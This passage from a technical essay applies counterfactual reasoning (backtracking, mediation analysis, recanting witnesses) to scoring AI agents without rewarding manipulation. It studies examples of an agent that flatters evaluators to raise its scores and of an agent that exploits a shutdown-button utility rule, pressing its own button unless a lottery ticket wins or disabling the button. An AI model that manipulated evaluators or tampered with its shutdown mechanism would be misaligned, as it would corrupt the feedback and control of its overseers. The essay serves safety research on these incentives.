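If flattery makes every careful reader lenient, a careful reader who sees flattery and stays strict breaks a causal law. On the fourth view, the law still holds, and we work out what must have been different beforehand for the flattery to have had no effect. Philosophers call this backtracking because it means reasoning from a supposed event back to causes that could have produced it.

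*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) illustrates the difference with a well-known firing squad example. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on him alone, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, we keep the rule that both riflemen shoot whenever the captain signals, and infer that there was no signal and no court order, so the prisoner lives.

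### From actual readers to altered ones

Several different pasts could often make the same supposition true, so we need a way to choose between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution, $P_B(U^*\mid U)$, where U stands for the actual background conditions and U* for the altered ones. For each actual background, it gives the probability of every altered background before we take the supposition into account. The calculation then has four steps:

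1. Multiply the probability of each actual background by the probability of each altered one given it. This gives a probability for every pair.
2. Discard the pairs whose actual half conflicts with what we observed or whose altered half conflicts with the supposition, and rescale the rest to sum to one.
3. Add up the remaining pairs to find the probability of each altered background.
4. Solve the original equations with those altered backgrounds.

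If e is the evidence about the actual world and s is the supposition, the probability of a score y is

$$P_B(Y^*=y\mid s,e)=\frac{\sum_{u,u^*}P(u)\,P_B(u^*\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[e\text{ at }u]\,\mathbf 1[s\text{ at }u^*]\,\mathbf 1[Y(u^*)=y]}{\sum_{u,u^*}P(u)\,P_B(u^*\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[e\text{ at }u]\,\mathbf 1[s\text{ at }u^*]}$$

Each $\mathbf 1[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

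The modeller has to choose $P_B$, which will usually favour backgrounds close to the actual one. But the modeller can also draw a new background from the whole population, regardless of what actually happened.

### Only skimmers stay strict

In the original mix, 80% of readers are careful and 20% are skimmers. If we draw the altered reader, who saw the flattering report and stayed strict, from this whole population, we discard the careful readers, because they all become lenient. That leaves the skimmers, who give the report a 7. The plain report leaves everyone strict, so we discard nobody, and it scores 6.2.

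The agent therefore flatters, whereas the interventionist score of 4.6 led it to write plainly. Choosing a distribution that favours similar readers doesn't change the score of 7, because the supposition can be true only if the reader is a skimmer.

Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, studies suppositions of this form, in which an action changes but a variable it normally affects stays the same. He splits the resulting change in the outcome into a part due to the altered circumstances and a part due to the action within those circumstances. Applied to the two reports, his method gives:

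| Report and reader | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report, reader from the whole population | 6.2 | |
| Plain report, skimmer | 7 | +0.8 |
| Flattering report, skimmer | 7 | 0 |

The flattering report's whole lead comes from replacing the reader. Skimmers would have given the plain report a 7 too.

We can shrink this lead by making the altered reader more like the actual one. Suppose the altered reader has the same type as the actual reader with probability q, and is otherwise drawn afresh from the population. Of the pairs we keep, a share of 0.8(1 − q) began with a careful reader, who gives the plain report a 6, and ended with a skimmer, who gives the flattering report a 7. The average lead is therefore 0.8(1 − q) points. It is zero when q = 1 and positive otherwise, so no choice of q gives the agent a reason to prefer the plain report.

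The distribution can also affect the plain report's score. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest making it symmetric, so that a change from one background to another is as likely as the reverse. They state that this is equivalent to preserving the population's mix, but Peña gives a counterexample whose numbers match our readers. If every altered reader has an even chance of being careful or a skimmer, the distribution is symmetric, but it turns an 80:20 population into a 50:50 one. The plain report would then score 6.5.

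If there are no skimmers, nobody can make the supposition true. We then discard every pair, so the formula divides zero by zero and there is no score. But if even one reader in a million is a skimmer, the score is 7 again.

### Choosing which past may change

A more detailed model might give an answer that doesn't involve skimmers. Suppose all readers are careful, but a few are distracted and a few have heard that the author is a flatterer. As before, both groups stay strict. The distracted readers give the flattering report a 7, and the forewarned readers give it a 3. When we draw from the whole population, the flattering report beats the plain report's 6 only if more than three quarters of these strict readers are distracted. So the agent's choice depends on the usual reason readers resist flattery, even if hardly any of them do.

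Designers could rule out some of these explanations. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, argue that unrestricted backtracking may be too permissive, because any background condition can change. They let the modeller specify which ones may change and hold the others at their actual values. For an ordinary careful reader, this gives:

| What may have been different | Score for the flattering report | What the agent does |
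|---|---|---|
| Whether the reader had a warning | 3 | Writes plainly |
| Whether the reader was distracted | 7 | Flatters |
| Neither | None | No comparison is possible |

De Aguas and Jullum add that observations don't generally determine how to pair actual backgrounds with altered ones. The designers therefore have to choose the pairing, and their choice may decide which report wins.

Peña considers this dependence useful because the distribution can represent a policy. In his example, a company wants to know how productivity would change if employees' circumstances led them to work from home while collaborating as much as before. Subsidized home offices might lead different employees to switch than flexible childcare would, with different results. Similarly, designers who planned to warn readers about flattery could use the distribution to describe what the warnings would change. But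 they would be forecasting the effect of the warnings rather than finding out how an unwarned reader would mark the report.

### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepts that people sometimes backtrack, meaning they infer that the past would have been different if the present were. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still angry. We could conclude that if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so we could also conclude that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis thinks either answer can be right in a suitable context, though not both at once. We ordinarily give the first, which keeps the past as it was.

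Lewis explains the ordinary reading by imagining that Nixon pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the world at one time fix what happens at every other time. So if Nixon had pressed the button without any violation of the laws, the world would have to differ from ours at every earlier time. Lewis prefers to keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the press, and then allow a small miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain.

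He ranks possible worlds by four rules, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Maximize the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly.
3. Avoid even small violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

A small miracle breaks the third rule but leaves the whole earlier past unchanged, which counts for more under the second rule. In the careful reader's case, the miracle might happen just when the compliments would have made them lenient. They would still be careful and would still have read the report, so they would give it a 4, provided the miracle didn't also affect how they marked.

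It is disputed whether Lewis's ranking keeps the past fixed. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that in many ordinary cases it does not, because of how irreversible processes behave.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) rejects the miracle. Under determinism, if you had blinked once more just now, either the laws or the distant past would have been different. Dorr keeps the laws and accepts a slightly different past. Lewis worried that small differences in the past would grow into large ones. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so if the past is finite, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like until shortly before the blink, and almost everything we normally say about history would still be true.

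This supports keeping the laws, but not the skimmers' 7. Dorr sets aside suppositions like "I would have jumped from this window only if there had been a safety net", which require us to imagine a noticeably different past. A tiny difference long ago might be enough to make a few neurons fire differently today. The careful reader would then still be careful and could still give a 4. That would break the example's equation for standards, but the equation only roughly describes readers and isn't a law of physics. We have to replace the reader only if we insist on keeping the model's equations.

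*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a definition of causation that allows both readings. Roughly, one event causes another if, with some true fact held fixed, the second would not have happened without the first. In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Normally Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy would have broken the bottle anyway. But if the closest world without Billy's throw is one where neither child throws, his throw counts as a cause. Also holding the background conditions fixed rules out this backtracking.

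In the report example, we could similarly hold the reader's type fixed. Under the supposition, the closest world is then one where the equation for standards fails and the careful reader gives a 4. If we let the type change, the reader in the closest world may be a skimmer who gives a 7.

### When the two readings agree

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show with simple arithmetic that backtracking and intervening sometimes agree. In their example, with two variables renamed here, X equals its own background condition, V equals X plus a second condition, and W equals X plus V plus a third. We observe X = 1, V = 2 and W = 2, so the three conditions are 1, 1 and −1. Now suppose that V had been 3:

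| How V comes to be 3 | X | W |
|---|---|---|
| We replace V's equation | 1 | 3 |
| V's own background condition rises to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X's background condition rises to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both conditions rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first two rows match because V's background condition affects only V. The other rows change X too, and X has a separate effect on W. If changes in X's condition are much less likely under the distribution than changes in V's, the backtracking answer approaches the interventional one.

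In the report example, the readings would agree if a passing mood could stop flattery from making a careful reader lenient and had no other effect. Backtracking could then change the mood and give the careful reader's 4. But in the original model, only a change of type can keep the reader strict, and the type also determines how they mark.

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that we can always get the interventional answer by changing the background conditions if the model is invertible, meaning that the values of all the variables correspond to a unique set of background conditions. The report model isn't invertible, because no type of reader corresponds to the combination of a flattering report, strict standards and a score of 4.

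Peña gives conditions under which the average interventional and backtracking effects agree. The altered population must have the same mix as the actual one. The background conditions for the action, the intermediate variable and the outcome must be independent and change independently. The intermediate variable must have two possible values, and its background condition must work like a fair coin that decides between them under either action. Without such conditions, the two effects can differ a lot. In one of his examples, the interventional direct effect is 1, while the backtracking effect is 0.65 with one distribution and 1.35 with another.

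We can also make interventions part of the background, as von Kügelgen and colleagues do by adding a switch to each equation. The switch is normally off, but it can override the equation with a chosen value. If there are no skimmers, a switch can set the careful reader's standards to strict, and the flattering report scores 4. If there are skimmers, the careful reader could instead become one, so the score depends on the probability of each change. Suppose that for a careful reader the switch is three times as likely as becoming a skimmer. The flattering report then scores 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.75, which is below that reader's 6 for the plain report.

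### An agent that cares only about a rare accident

Stuart Armstrong proposed a related device for a question-answering oracle. Its message travels along a noisy wire, and there is a tiny chance, p, that random noise erases the message before anyone reads it. The designers give the oracle a constant utility, C, if this doesn't happen. If u is the utility it pursues when the message is erased, the expected utility of action a is

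$$(1-p)\,C+p\,\mathbb E[u\mid a,\text{erased}]$$

If the action can't affect p, the first term is the same for every action. The oracle therefore chooses whatever would be best if nobody read its message, however unlikely the message is to go unread.

The oracle can know that people will probably read the message, but it has nothing to gain in the worlds where they do. Armstrong compares this to doubling an agent's reward in worlds where a fair coin lands heads. The agent then acts as if the chance of heads were two thirds, and studying the coin doesn't change this. If the agent had instead started with a mistaken belief about the coin, the evidence would gradually correct that belief.

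But an agent that supposes an accident may also draw conclusions about the past. Armstrong imagines an agent that is certain nobody assassinated John F. Kennedy. At first it would think the films were fakes and the witnesses deluded. As no hoaxer confessed and the evidence kept accumulating, it would start to expect more evidence of the same kind. Eventually its predictions would be nearly normal, even though its account of the past was still strange.

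For an oracle, Armstrong instead wants a normal past and a different future, so he looks for an accident that the agent can't predict from earlier events, such as a quantum event or the outcome of a chaotic process.

An evaluator needs a different accident, because they have to read the report. Suppose a random device warns 1% of readers about flattery. Careful readers who receive the warning give the flattering report a 3 and the plain one the usual 6, while skimmers ignore the warning. With the original mix of readers, the scores depend on what we suppose:

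| Supposition | Plain report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| The reader stayed strict | 6.2 | 6.85 |
| The device warned the reader | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Staying strict after flattery is strong evidence that a reader is a skimmer, since skimmers make up 20% of all readers and warned careful readers make up only 0.8%. The warning is no evidence about the reader's type, because the device issued it at random. Conditioning on the warning therefore keeps careful readers in the group being considered, which makes the agent write plainly.

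This can change once the agent sees how the reader reacts. Suppose a careful reader becomes lenient after the first report. The agent still cares only about worlds where the device sent a warning, so it must act as if the reader received one and became lenient for some other reason. It would then treat the reader as lenient for the next report, and flattery would score higher, 9 to 8. Armstrong accepts that an oracle could make such strange inferences after someone has evidently read its message. He proposes resetting it before then.

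### Pressing the button unless the ticket wins

The other danger is that the agent may control the event assumed in the score. Armstrong's rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* fixes the probability of each state of a shutdown button, but then calculates what the agent should expect given each state. A commenter pointed out that the agent can make one of those states evidence of good luck.

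Suppose the rule gives a 90% chance that nobody presses the button. Ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and nothing if someone does. The agent can instead enter a free lottery with a one in a thousand chance of a prize worth 100, and press the button itself unless it wins.

| Plan | If not pressed | If pressed | Value under the rule | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
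| Enter the lottery | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.1 |

(The real average for work assumes that people really do press the button a tenth of the time.)

If the button is up, the agent must have won, so the rule credits it with the full prize. The odds make no difference, so a one in a billion chance of the same prize would also be worth 90 under the rule.

The commenter claimed that excellent outcomes become almost certain whether we suppose the button is pressed or not. This is only half right, because if the agent has pressed the button, it has lost. A more elaborate scheme can't fix this. For any action a,

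$$P(\text{great}\mid a)=P(\text{up}\mid a)\,P(\text{great}\mid a,\text{up})+P(\text{down}\mid a)\,P(\text{great}\mid a,\text{down})$$

The real chance of a great outcome is therefore a weighted average of its chances in the two states. If the outcome were almost certain in both, it would be almost certain in reality. But the exploit works even if the outcome is almost certain in only one state, as long as the rule gives that state some weight.

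Intervening avoids the problem. If we set the button to "not pressed" by replacing its equation, the losing ticket still loses, and the lottery is worth at most 0.1.

An agent could use the same trick on an evaluator. Suppose all readers are careful, and the agent submits a guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right. A program checks the guess and adds compliments only if it is wrong. A strict reader gives a correct guess 10. If we suppose the reader stayed strict, the guess must have been right, so the plan scores 10 and beats the plain report's 6. Holding each guess at its actual result doesn't help if we average over all the cases that fit the supposition, because the guess is right in every one of them.

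Armstrong's random accident blocks this exploit if the agent can neither influence nor predict it. The agent learns nothing about its lottery ticket by supposing that noise struck a wire. A different problem arises if the agent can influence the accident. Suppose it earns utility only in worlds where the button stays up. The lottery is then worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, because the winning worlds are weighted by their real probability, but disabling the button raises the value of ordinary work from 9 to 10. One commenter worried that an agent with even a tiny chance of bringing about the worlds it cared about might be extraordinarily keen to try.

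### Staying among the worlds that the laws allow

Despite these problems, backtracking has one clear advantage over intervening, which is that every score it gives comes from a situation that the model's laws allow. The skimmers' 7 comes from such a situation, but the careful reader's 4 does not.

This also means designers don't have to settle how the score equation treats impossible readers. When every evaluator was careful, three score equations fitted the same facts but gave different scores for a strict reader of the flattering report. Backtracking gives no answer about that reader under any of the three. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that two models with the same background conditions, and the same solution for each condition, always have the same backtracking counterfactuals.

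Nobody can fly a kite that the agent has burned or check figures against data it has deleted. If the model includes those facts, backtracking gives no score when we suppose that someone does so. The missing score can be a useful warning, whereas an edited model may give a score that is then used to train the agent.

But the same theorem shows that backtracking can't distinguish a model in which X causes Y from one in which Y causes X, or from one in which both have a common cause, if the models have the same solutions. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis, not as a replacement for interventions. They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not when asked about its effects. Designers who want to know what mark a report would receive are asking about an effect.

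Backtracking is better suited to checking the evaluators. It shows that the readers who resist flattery are the ones who skim, so a designer who selected evaluators for resistance alone would end up with careless readers. Warning randomly chosen readers would make some careful readers resist too, and designers could collect the marks they actually give. However, those readers would give the flattering report a 3, and the warning would have caused the missing point.

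## Whether data can reveal the imagined score

Training an agent on the imagined score requires knowing what mark a careful reader would give the flattering report if they stayed strict. The obvious source is records of past evaluations. Suppose these records show which report each reader saw, whether the reader became lenient and what mark they gave, but not whether the reader was careful or skimmed.

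### What the records give

The standard tool is Pearl's mediation formula, which also gave the heart attack forecast for nicotine-free cigarettes. For the flattering report it is

$$\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{flattering},\,Z=z]\;P(Z=z\mid \text{plain})$$

Everyone is strict after a plain report, so the formula gives all its weight to people who read the flattering report and stayed strict. In the original mix of readers, these are all skimmers, who gave it a 7. The formula therefore returns 7, although the imagined score is 4.6. The plain report scores 6.2, so an agent trained on the formula's answer will flatter.

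The formula fails because of confounding, since the reader's type affects both their standards and their mark. Giving out the reports at random would put the same mix of readers in both groups, but it wouldn't help, because the readers' types would still determine who stays strict after flattery.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains why a hidden cause like this doesn't prevent us from answering an ordinary question. For example, we can work out the flattering report's real average of 8.6 from the lenient and strict readers' marks without knowing anyone's type. To work out the imagined score, we would need marks from careful readers with standards that only the other report gives them, and the records contain none.

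If we recorded each reader's type, we could apply the formula separately to careful readers and skimmers. This still fails in the original example, because no careful reader stays strict after flattery. But suppose a tenth of them stayed strict by luck, and gave the report the same marks they would otherwise have given under strict standards. The separate calculations would give 4 and 7, which average to the correct 4.6. Without the types, the same records would give about 6.1.

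An experiment that could force readers to be strict would also give a score of 4.6. We would choose readers at random and keep their standards strict while they read the flattering report. But the experiment must change nothing else, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) cautions that intervening on one variable may have unintended side effects. For example, the randomly assigned warnings about flattery also made careful readers harsher, so the score was 3.8.

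### The same reader after two different reports

Forcing strictness is enough here because a plain report leaves everyone strict. If it left some readers lenient, we would also need to know how those readers in particular would mark the flattering report. Nobody can observe one reader's first reaction to both reports, so the usual approach is to assume cross-world independence:

$$Y_{\text{flattering},\,z}\;\perp\;Z_{\text{plain}}\quad\text{for every } z$$

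Under this assumption, the mark a reader would give the flattering report if their standards were set to z is statistically unrelated to the standards they would have after a plain report. This holds trivially in our original example, because standards after a plain report don't vary. But the formula still fails there because of ordinary confounding among the people who read the flattering report.

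The formula can also fail without such confounding. Suppose evaluators either approve or reject a report, and half of them are impatient.

| Reader | Standards after the plain report | Flattering report, strict | Flattering report, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Strict | Reject | Approve |
| Patient | Lenient | Approve | Approve |

After the flattering report, half the readers in each group become strict purely by chance. In the records, strict readers approve the report half the time and lenient readers always do. A plain report would make half of all readers strict, so the mediation formula predicts that 75% would approve the flattering report at that level of strictness. The correct figure is 50%, because the readers whom a plain report would make strict are the ones who reject the flattering report when strict. If 60% of readers approve the plain report, the formula wrongly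 ranks the flattering report above the plain one.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a gene that damages the knee and slows people's walking. Surgery replaces the joint and ends this effect, but the gene also worsens surgical scars, which lowers quality of life. With or without surgery, the gene affects only one of the two outcomes, so it does not confound them among patients who had the same treatment. It does, however, link the walking speed a patient would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it.

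If designers suspect impatience, they can measure it before anyone reads a report and apply the formula within each group, which gives the correct 50%. Steen and Vansteelandt describe this kind of adjustment in a trial that offered job-search workshops to 1,249 unemployed people and a booklet of tips to another 552. To find out how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from finding work, the researchers adjusted for how depressed people were beforehand. But the workshops might also have raised people's confidence, which could affect both their chances of finding work and their mental health. Adjusting for confidence in the same way wouldn't work, because the workshops would have changed it.

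### A score that no experiment reveals

An evaluator's impression of the agent can play the same part as confidence does in that trial. In the following example, an agent either acts or does nothing. The evaluator forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, W, and their mood, Z, copies it. The score is 1 if the mood and the impression differ and 0 if they match. (This is an odd way to score, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

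```
action (A) ---> impression (W) -----------> score (Y)
                      |                        ^
                      +--- cut ---> mood (Z) --+
```

Let U be a fair coin that stands for the evaluator's background conditions. Two models describe how the impression might arise:

- **No effect:** the impression is U, whatever the agent does.
- **Reversal:** the impression is U if the agent does nothing and the opposite of U if it acts.

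The reversal model has the agent changing everyone's mind, but half the evaluators start out favourable and half unfavourable, so the totals stay the same. Experiments give identical results in both models:

| What the experimenter sets | Impression | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The action only | Favourable half the time | 0 |
| The mood, with or without the action | Favourable half the time | 0.5 |
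| The impression, but not the mood | As set | 0 |
| Both the impression and the mood | As set | 0 if they match, 1 if they differ |

If doing nothing is the default and the arrow from the impression to the mood is cut, the score depends on the impression the evaluator has when the agent acts and the mood they would have had if it had done nothing. Acting scores 0 in the no-effect model, where both are U, and 1 in the reversal model, where they are opposites. Doing nothing scores 0 in both models. If acting also carried a small penalty, the agent would act under the reversal model and do nothing under the no-effect model, and no experiment could show which model was right.

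Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a general test for this problem. A variable W, other than the action, is a recanting witness if the causal diagram contains all three of these paths:

1. A path from the action to W on which every arrow is kept.
2. A path from W to the score on which every arrow is kept.
3. A path from W to the score with at least one cut arrow.

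They prove that experiments can't determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions if there is a recanting witness. If there isn't one, experiments can determine the effect, provided that no background condition affects more than one variable. The variable is called a recanting witness because it seems to change its story, behaving along one path as if the agent had acted and along another as if it hadn't.

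Avin and colleagues illustrate the test with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

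The problem doesn't depend on an extreme case like the reversal model. Avin and colleagues' proof uses two models in which a treatment lowers the chance of some response from two thirds to one third. In one, the treatment changes everybody, with two thirds of people losing the response and the other third gaining it. In the other, a third of people lose it and nobody else changes. Telling the models apart would require seeing the same person both with and without the treatment.

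### Why an evaluator's impression is often the witness

The original diagram of the two reports has no recanting witness, which is a variable that lies on both a path we cut and a path we keep. Its arrows to the standards and to the score both start at the report itself, so we can cut the first and keep the second. But flattery affects a reader's standards only through the reader's impression of the report, meaning what they notice and how they take it, and that impression also informs the score. Once we add the impression to the diagram, it is a recanting witness. This problem is hard to avoid when the evaluator has to see the agent's work without being changed by it.

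Avin and colleagues also show that any effect that passes their test is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. Farquhar and colleagues must also cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state, such as the one from an evaluator's workload to their standards. The workload then becomes a witness if it also affects the reward in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify their objective.

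Andrews and Didelez note that a witness causes no problem if its value under one action is a known function of its value under the other. For example, if every reader took in the same facts from each report, we would know what they had noticed in both cases. But real readers miss different things, and a reader who overlooks the compliments in one report may or may not overlook missing findings in another.

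More elaborate experiments don't necessarily help either. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask in *Counterfactual Realizability* which counterfactual quantities physical experiments can sample directly, some of which are more accessible than people commonly believe. Splitting the evaluation between two people was an experiment of this kind. But with one evaluator, the score would have to depend on the impression that follows when the AI acts, and the mood on the impression that follows when it does nothing. That runs into the limit from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* on giving one person's mechanism two conflicting inputs.

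### What the repairs cost

Several methods still produce a number, or a range of numbers, for the score in the impression example:

| Method | Score for acting |
|---|---|
| Correct answer in the no-effect model | 0 |
| Correct answer in the reversal model | 1 |
| Mediation formula, using only action, mood and score | 0 |
| Assuming cross-world independence | 0.5 |
| Drawing the mood at random | 0.5 |
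| Bounds from experiments | 0 to 1 |

Cross-world independence, the simplest assumption that would fix this, is false in both models. The evaluator's impression when the agent acts is either always the same as their impression when it does nothing or always the opposite, so the two impressions are never independent.

Bounds don't require that assumption. For a score that is either 0 or 1, let $p_z$ be the share of evaluators who would have state z under the default action, and let $q_z$ be the share who would give a 1 if someone set their state to z and the agent acted. We don't know how far these two groups overlap, but the overlap can't be larger than the smaller group or smaller than $p_z+q_z-1$. Adding up the possible overlaps gives

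$$\sum_z \max(0,\;p_z+q_z-1)\;\le\;\text{imagined score}\;\le\;\sum_z \min(p_z,\;q_z)$$

In the impression example, every share is one half, so the score could be anything from 0 to 1. For the impatient readers, the approval rate could be anything from 50% to 100%. The plain report's 60% is within that range, so the data don't show which report is better. If the plain report's approval rate were 40%, the bounds alone would show that the flattering report scores higher.

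Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds where possible, but the bounds they calculated were often wide. In one of their simulations, the mediation formula was off by only about 0.04, while the bounds on the direct effect ran from −0.424 to 0.566. The formula did worse with a continuous outcome, where its errors reached about three residual standard deviations. Researchers wouldn't know whether the formula's error was small or large in their own study.

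Stronger assumptions about the model can also remove the ambiguity. If the model is linear, an action shifts everyone's impression by the same amount, so we can calculate an evaluator's impression under one action from their impression under the other. We could instead assume that acting never makes an impression less favourable. Half the evaluators are favourable whether or not the AI acts, so under this assumption acting changes nobody's impression and the score is 0.

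We could also assume that changing the report has the same effect on the mark whatever the reader's standards are. This is false in our earlier example, where careful readers prefer the plain report if they are strict and the flattering one if they are lenient. We need some knowledge of how evaluators work to justify each of these assumptions.

### A simulator always has an answer

If designers write the equations themselves, they don't need to estimate anything, because a complete model already determines its counterfactuals. A simulator of our evaluator would contain either the no-effect rule or the reversal rule, and running it would give the score. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective this way, and doing so added less than 15% to training time in their simulated recommender.

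The designers still have to choose between the two rules, and no experiment on real evaluators can guide that choice. A simulator that fits every experiment perfectly could still give the wrong imagined score. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent that can't observe part of the state can't compute the objective itself, although designers who know the hidden part still can. Often, neither the agent nor the designers will be able to observe an evaluator's standards.

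An AI judge makes this easier because it can serve as its own simulator. Rerunning the same judge after each action would distinguish the no-effect model from the reversal model. To compute the score, researchers would also have to find the parts of the network that represent the judge's impression and its standards, and combine values from the two runs. If the same internal features represent both, there may be no clean way to separate them.

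### Asking a different question

Some researchers replace the imagined score with a quantity that experiments can reveal. One way is to split the action into separable parts, as a cigarette can be split into nicotine and everything else. Another is to give each evaluator a mood drawn at random from the moods evaluators have under the default action, instead of the mood that particular evaluator would have had.

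In the impression example, random moods give a score of 0.5, for the same reason that Olah and Taylor's objective gave the agent half a point in the copying game. Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, describe two other problems with random draws. The direct and indirect effects may no longer add up to the total effect. And, as the statistician Caleb Miles showed, an effect can have the opposite sign from the effect on every individual. An agent trained on such an effect could learn to prefer a report that is worse with every reader.

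Lai and colleagues propose treating cross-world independence as a modelling problem. They trace violations of it to mediators (variables through which the action affects the outcome) that are missing from the model. They suggest dealing with cross-world confounding by including enough mediators, just as researchers already deal with ordinary confounding by measuring enough confounders. Researchers could also add a hypothetical mediator to test how sensitive their results are to a missing one.

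This helps designers decide what to measure. If skimming is a habit readers already have, it is a confounder, and designers can record it in advance. If flattery makes readers skim, skimming is a mediator and a possible witness. Lai and colleagues warn that data often can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator without prior knowledge.

But adding the impression to the model doesn't recover the score we want. Lai and colleagues distinguish two levels of detail when there are two mediators, such as impression and mood. Separating three effects requires only a weaker form of cross-world independence, in which the impression has the same value wherever it is used, so nobody has to have two impressions at once. Our score needs the impression's direct effect on the mark without its effect through the mood, which means separating all four paths. This requires the stronger assumption that an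 evaluator's impression when the agent acts is unrelated to the impression the same evaluator would have had otherwise. That is hard to believe of a real person, and it leads back to the score of 0.5.

Designers can at least find out in advance whether their data can determine the imagined score. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* gives an algorithm that determines whether a causal diagram, together with the available records and experiments, fixes the value of a nested counterfactual.

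### What the four views make of it

On the view that the causal model always gives an answer, there is a fact about whether the score for acting is 0 or 1, but we can't tell which from experiments. This view is consistent, but it means the agent learns whatever the designers assumed about a fact they couldn't check. A defender can reply that psychology or the internals of an AI judge might support one model over the other, even if experiments on evaluators can't.

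People who require an intervention that someone could carry out have a reason to reject the question. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* proves that, in Pearl's models, its approach and nested counterfactuals stay closely connected except when there is a recanting witness. In that case, no way of splitting the action corresponds to the imagined score, because both paths run through the same impression. On this view, designers don't need to settle any difference between the two models.

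I think that is too strong for AI judges, because running the judge twice could show which model is right. For human evaluators it seems like good practical advice, whatever one thinks about the meaning of the question.

Someone who thinks the imagined world is incoherent would object mainly to the reversal model. In that model, acting scores 1 only if the evaluator marks according to one impression while their mood reflects the opposite one. In the no-effect model, the evaluator's impression and mood match, as they do in real evaluators. So the objection depends on which model is true, and experiments can't show whether the designers are asking about an evaluator who couldn't exist.

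Data can reveal the score that backtracking gives. Backtracking keeps the rule that mood copies impression, so the two always match and acting scores 0 in both models. In the report example, backtracking gives a score of 7, which matches the mediation formula's result from the records, but this is the mark skimmers give, not the mark a careful reader would give.

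## What an agent learns from scores given in a world that cannot occur

Even if designers can't check the imagined score, they can choose a value for it and train an agent on that value. What the agent learns depends on where the imagined evaluator is represented. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator appears only in the trainer's calculations, and the agent receives a number. An agent that plans ahead may instead include the uninfluenced evaluator in its own planning model and use it to predict how each report would score. If the numbers come from a learned scoring model, the designers are using it to predict the scores of a kind of reader who never appears in its training data.

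### An agent that only receives the number

With the original mix of readers, the imagined scores were 6.2 for the plain report and 4.6 for the flattering one. By the standard formula for ideal training, an agent that starts out writing the flattering report half the time would write it about 17% of the time after training on these scores with β = 1, compared with 92% after training on the ordinary scores.

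This calculation doesn't depend on whether the reader who gave the 4 could exist. The agent would learn the same thing from numbers a designer typed in. It doesn't have to represent a careful reader who sees flattery and stays strict, so the charge of incoherence applies to the trainer's calculation and not to anything in the agent. But if the number is wrong, like the 7 from the records, the agent learns the wrong habit just as easily.

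Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this arrangement in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and earn a point per click. Users who click become more loyal, so their type appears more often, and users become more interested in whatever they are shown. The networks learn by gradient descent for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst.

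The copying rewards manipulation because a network that has made its users predictable scores well and gets copied. The researchers therefore based copying on the score each network would have received if its users had kept their starting preferences, or had developed the preferences expected under a default. The networks did not have to represent these imagined users.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training. The recommendations were about as accurate, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. The researchers intended this, because they consider it fair to earn loyalty through good service. A rival method, which keeps moving the networks to new groups of users, seemed to work well early on because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

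But the edited score did not stop the drift, since even random recommendations cause some. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it shows users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. A bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to influences from many directions.

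An agent might change an evaluator's standards even when it has no incentive to. If readers become lenient after any report that is pleasant to read, an agent that has learned to write well will make them lenient.

### An agent that plans in the edited model

The other experiment is the game in which a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. The agent has three possible actions:

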